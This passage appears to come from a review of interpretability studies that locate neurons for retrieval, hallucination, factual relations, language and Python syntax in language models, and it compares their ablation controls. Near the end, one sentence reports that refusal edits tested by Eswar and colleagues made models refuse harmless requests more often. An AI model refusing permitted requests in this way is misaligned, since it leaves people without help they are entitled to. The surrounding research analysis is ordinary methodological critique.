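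Kadir and colleagues compared a ranking based on decodable information with one based on ablation. In their task, a model must copy a domain name or an IP address from a record in the prompt. They first used ablation to find the attention heads that matter for this task, between one and nine per model, then ranked the individual output coordinates of these heads. These coordinates, which they call neurons, are not MLP neurons.

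The causal ranking orders coordinates by how much the log probability of the right answer falls when each one is set to zero. The other ranking orders them by information gain, the mutual information between a coordinate's activation and whether the prompt is a retrieval task.

The researchers then built a detector for retrieval tasks from the top coordinate in the causal ranking, and tested it on new internet records and trivia questions. The score below is the AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random retrieval task above a random other prompt. Guessing gives 0.5:

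| Model | Same top coordinate in both rankings? | One coordinate, original data | One coordinate, new data | Whole heads, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Yes | 1.000 | 0.535 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | No, but same head | 0.665 | 0.422 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 1.000 | 0.285 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | No, but same head | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.995 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | No, but same head | 0.969 | 0.463 | 0.971 |

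The causal and correlational rankings agreed in only one model, and in that model the single coordinate was almost useless as a detector on the new data. Agreement between the two methods therefore doesn't guarantee that a finding will hold for other inputs. The model may still have used the coordinate on the new data, but the researchers would have to repeat the ablation there to find out.

Detectors built from 20 heads per model had an AUC of 1.000 on held-out data. In another control, however, they flagged every prompt that asked for a website's IP address without supplying a record, so they were responding to the question's wording. Choosing heads by a stricter criterion fixed this in the three Qwen models but not in the two Gemma models.

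### Hallucination neurons

In 2025, Gao and colleagues used a probe to identify "H-Neurons", which they associate with hallucinations (false answers that a model makes up). In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B. They asked each question ten times and kept only those the model got right every time or never. They trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the contributions of all 348,160 MLP neurons.

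The classifier is trained with an L1 penalty on the sum of its weights' absolute values, which pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. In each experiment, two to ten neurons kept a nonzero weight, and these are the H-Neurons. The classifiers for Gemma worked very well on biomedical questions (AUC 0.97) and reasonably well on trivia (0.81), but poorly on general web questions (0.63).

A good prediction doesn't mean that the selected neurons are special. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on them:

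| Weight on first neuron | Weight on second neuron | L1 penalty | L2 penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three classifiers make the same predictions. The L1 penalty is also the same for all three, so with that penalty, small chance variations in the data can decide which neuron gets named. The L2 penalty is smallest when the weight is shared equally.

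Cavus and colleagues found signs of this problem in Gemma. Of 22 H-Neurons from three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with a neuron that the classifier had not selected. When they resampled the training data and repeated the selection, the resulting sets of neurons had an average Jaccard overlap between 0.45 and 0.69. With an L2 penalty, at most a quarter of the H-Neurons were still among the top neurons.

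The signal is more general than the particular neurons selected. The neurons selected for biomedical questions and for web questions did not overlap, yet the classifier trained on web questions had an AUC of 0.81 on the biomedical ones.

The evidence that H-Neurons cause hallucinations is weak. Setting nine of them to zero in Gemma lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Doing the same with random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop doesn't depend on which neurons were chosen. Cavus and colleagues report a significant effect, but they tested it against the intact model, not against suppressing random neurons.

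The drop in accuracy also does not fit the neurons' name, because suppressing neurons that produce false answers should have raised accuracy. One reason could be that Cavus and colleagues kept neurons with both positive and negative weights, so the set may include some that are more active when the model answers correctly. They also did not test other abilities, and they acknowledge that general damage could explain the drop.

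### Relation-specific neurons

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, did better at testing for general damage. They looked for neurons in Llama 2 7B and 13B that serve a relation, such as "company and its CEO", regardless of the company. They counted each output coordinate of the three MLP matrices as a neuron, which gives about 836,000 in the 7B model. Some of these neurons are therefore coordinates of the MLP block's output to the residual stream.

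One study scored each neuron by how well its average output over a prompt separates one relation from eleven others, then set the outputs of the top 3,000 to zero. It tested the model on 50 facts per relation, whose subjects had not been used in the scoring. Accuracy fell clearly for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons changed little.

The effect on other relations is a better control than disabling random units, because the random units came from the whole model, while the selected ones are mostly in the middle layers. Average accuracy on the other relations stayed fairly stable with up to 3,000 or 10,000 units disabled, depending on the relation, whereas general damage to the model would have lowered it too.

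The separation isn't complete. The relations "father" and "mother" shared 2,053 of their 3,000 units, probably because many of the same people appeared in the facts for both. Disabling the units for a person's professional sport strongly affected answers about their playing position, but not the other way round. The model answered questions about people's mothers more accurately when the researchers disabled the units for any of five other relations.

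Many of the units also seem to work together. Liu and colleagues found 103 questions that the 7B model answered correctly with 1,000 units disabled but not with 3,000. When they disabled only the additional 2,000, the model failed on 25 of these questions. It failed on the other 78 only when they disabled both groups.

The units might respond to the wording of a question, since the search and the test used the same English templates. But disabling them also lowered accuracy on most relations in five other languages, which is evidence against this explanation. In one notable exception, disabling the 13B model's units for a landmark's country reduced accuracy to zero in English but not in German.

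The other possibility is that some units promote common answers. Liu and colleagues used different subjects in the search and the test, but the same answers can appear in both. Hundreds of landmarks are spread over seven continents, so units that promote continent names would look specific to the relation "landmark and its continent". Asking for continents in another way, such as which continent an animal lives on, would test this.

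### A language network or a few outliers?

Large activations can suggest a function where there is none. Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing its responses to sentences with its responses to lists of non-words. In 2024, AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this method to language models, choosing the units whose activations differed most between the two. Setting these units to zero made the models perform worse, and the units' activations predicted human brain data better than those of random units. They concluded that they had found a language network.

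Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) object in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that the method may have found outliers instead. Some units have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, so even a small relative change in them produces a large absolute difference. Zeroing massive activations wrecks Llama 2, so setting such units to zero could wreck a model even if they have nothing to do with language.

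How serious this objection is depends partly on the selection score. Take two invented units:

| | Average on sentences | Average on non-words | Typical spread | Difference | Difference ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 100 | 95 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary unit | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The outlier ranks first by plain difference, but the ordinary unit ranks first when the difference is divided by the spread, as in a test of statistical significance. Large values alone would not put a unit at the top of the second ranking. The objection to zero ablation applies whichever ranking is used. Hanna and colleagues show that the damage has another plausible explanation, and a comparison with units of similar size from the same layers would help show which is right.

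Hanna and colleagues also looked for a language network by finding circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of the tasks test the form of language, such as subject-verb agreement, and five require facts or reasoning. Each circuit is a set of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance on its task.

The first five circuits had a median overlap of only 0.15, compared with 0.11 between circuits from different groups. They should have had much more in common if one network handled the form of language. But circuits for formal tasks performed other formal tasks better than they performed tasks involving facts or reasoning, so they may share some mechanism that the overlap doesn't capture. Neither result directly tests the units that AlKhamissi and colleagues selected, because the circuits don't distinguish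 individual neurons.

### Neurons for parts of a programming language

Wilam avoids the outlier problem by measuring each neuron against its own normal behaviour. The study uses OpenCoder-1.5B, a model for code with 147,456 MLP neurons, and looks for neurons that respond to elements of Python such as the "for" loop. It needs three sets of computer-generated code:

- Set A contains the element in its role, such as "for" at the start of a loop.
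- Set B contains the same word outside that role, for example in a comment or a name.
- Set C is ordinary code, which shows how much each neuron's activation usually varies at that kind of position.

A neuron's score is then roughly

score = (average on A − average on B) / usual spread in C

Here are three invented neurons:

| Neuron | Average on A | Average on B | Usual spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
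| P | 12 | 10 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Q | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Neuron P is the most active, but its activity varies just as much on ordinary code. Neuron R responds equally to the word "for" in a loop and in a comment. Only neuron Q responds specifically to the loop. Wilam calls the 5% of neurons with the highest scores the element's carriers.

To check whether the selection is repeatable, Wilam generated the code twice with different names and surroundings. The two sets of carriers for "for" loops overlapped by 87%, compared with 5% for random sets. The word "for" alone can't explain the selection, because it also appears in comprehensions (short expressions that build a list), and the carriers for loops and comprehensions overlapped by only about 25%. However, carriers from the two rounds overlapped by 28% even in models with random weights, so finding the same neurons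 more often than chance predicts doesn't show that the model has learned to use them.

To test whether the model uses the carriers, Wilam set them to zero and measured the loss at positions where Python's grammar determines the next token. This was possible for 16 elements. At the last checkpoint, after about 2 trillion tokens of training, removing the carriers raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than removing random sets of the same size. An extra 0.40 nats lowers the probability of the right token by about a third. The difference was 0.06 nats after 4 billion tokens, so the carriers' influence grew during training.

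The result is solid for the elements as a group but less so for individual elements. For 14 of the 16 elements, the carriers did more damage than the average of 200 random sets. In a stricter comparison, they did more damage than every one of 320 random sets for only 8 elements. A few random sets were very harmful, presumably because they included neurons that the whole model depends on.

If removing neurons does more damage, that doesn't necessarily mean they are better named. When Wilam used a single spread for all kinds of position, removing the chosen neurons raised the loss by 0.73 nats more than removing random sets, almost twice the gap found with its more complex score. According to Wilam, the simpler score also picks neurons whose activations are large because of their position in the code, and removing large activations tends to do more harm.

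### Which controls made the difference?

The studies differ in which alternative explanations they address:

| Alternative explanation | Knowledge neurons | Relation-specific neurons | Hallucination neurons | Python carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any set of this size would do as much damage | Comparison with the most active neurons | Ten random sets | Random neurons from the same layers | 200 random sets |
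| The damage is general | Few neurons shared between relations | Accuracy on eleven other relations | Not tested | Damage measured only for the element itself |
| The neurons respond to a word or wording | Several wordings, but always the same answer | Five other languages, but answers can recur | Neurons differ between sets of questions | Same word outside its role |

The evidence for a selective effect is strongest for the relation-specific neurons, because Liu and colleagues directly measured the damage to other relations. Wilam controls best for the word itself, but the neurons that carry "for" loops are concentrated among neurons that also carry many other elements. Removing them and measuring the loss on "try" statements would show how specific they are. The refusal edits that Eswar and colleagues tested show why specificity matters, since they also made the models refuse harmless requests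 more often.

All four studies in the table also set activations to zero, which can push a model into a state that never occurs on real text. A better replacement would be each carrier's average activation on "for" in a comment, which is available from Wilam's second set. This would remove what distinguishes a loop but keep the neuron's response to the word.
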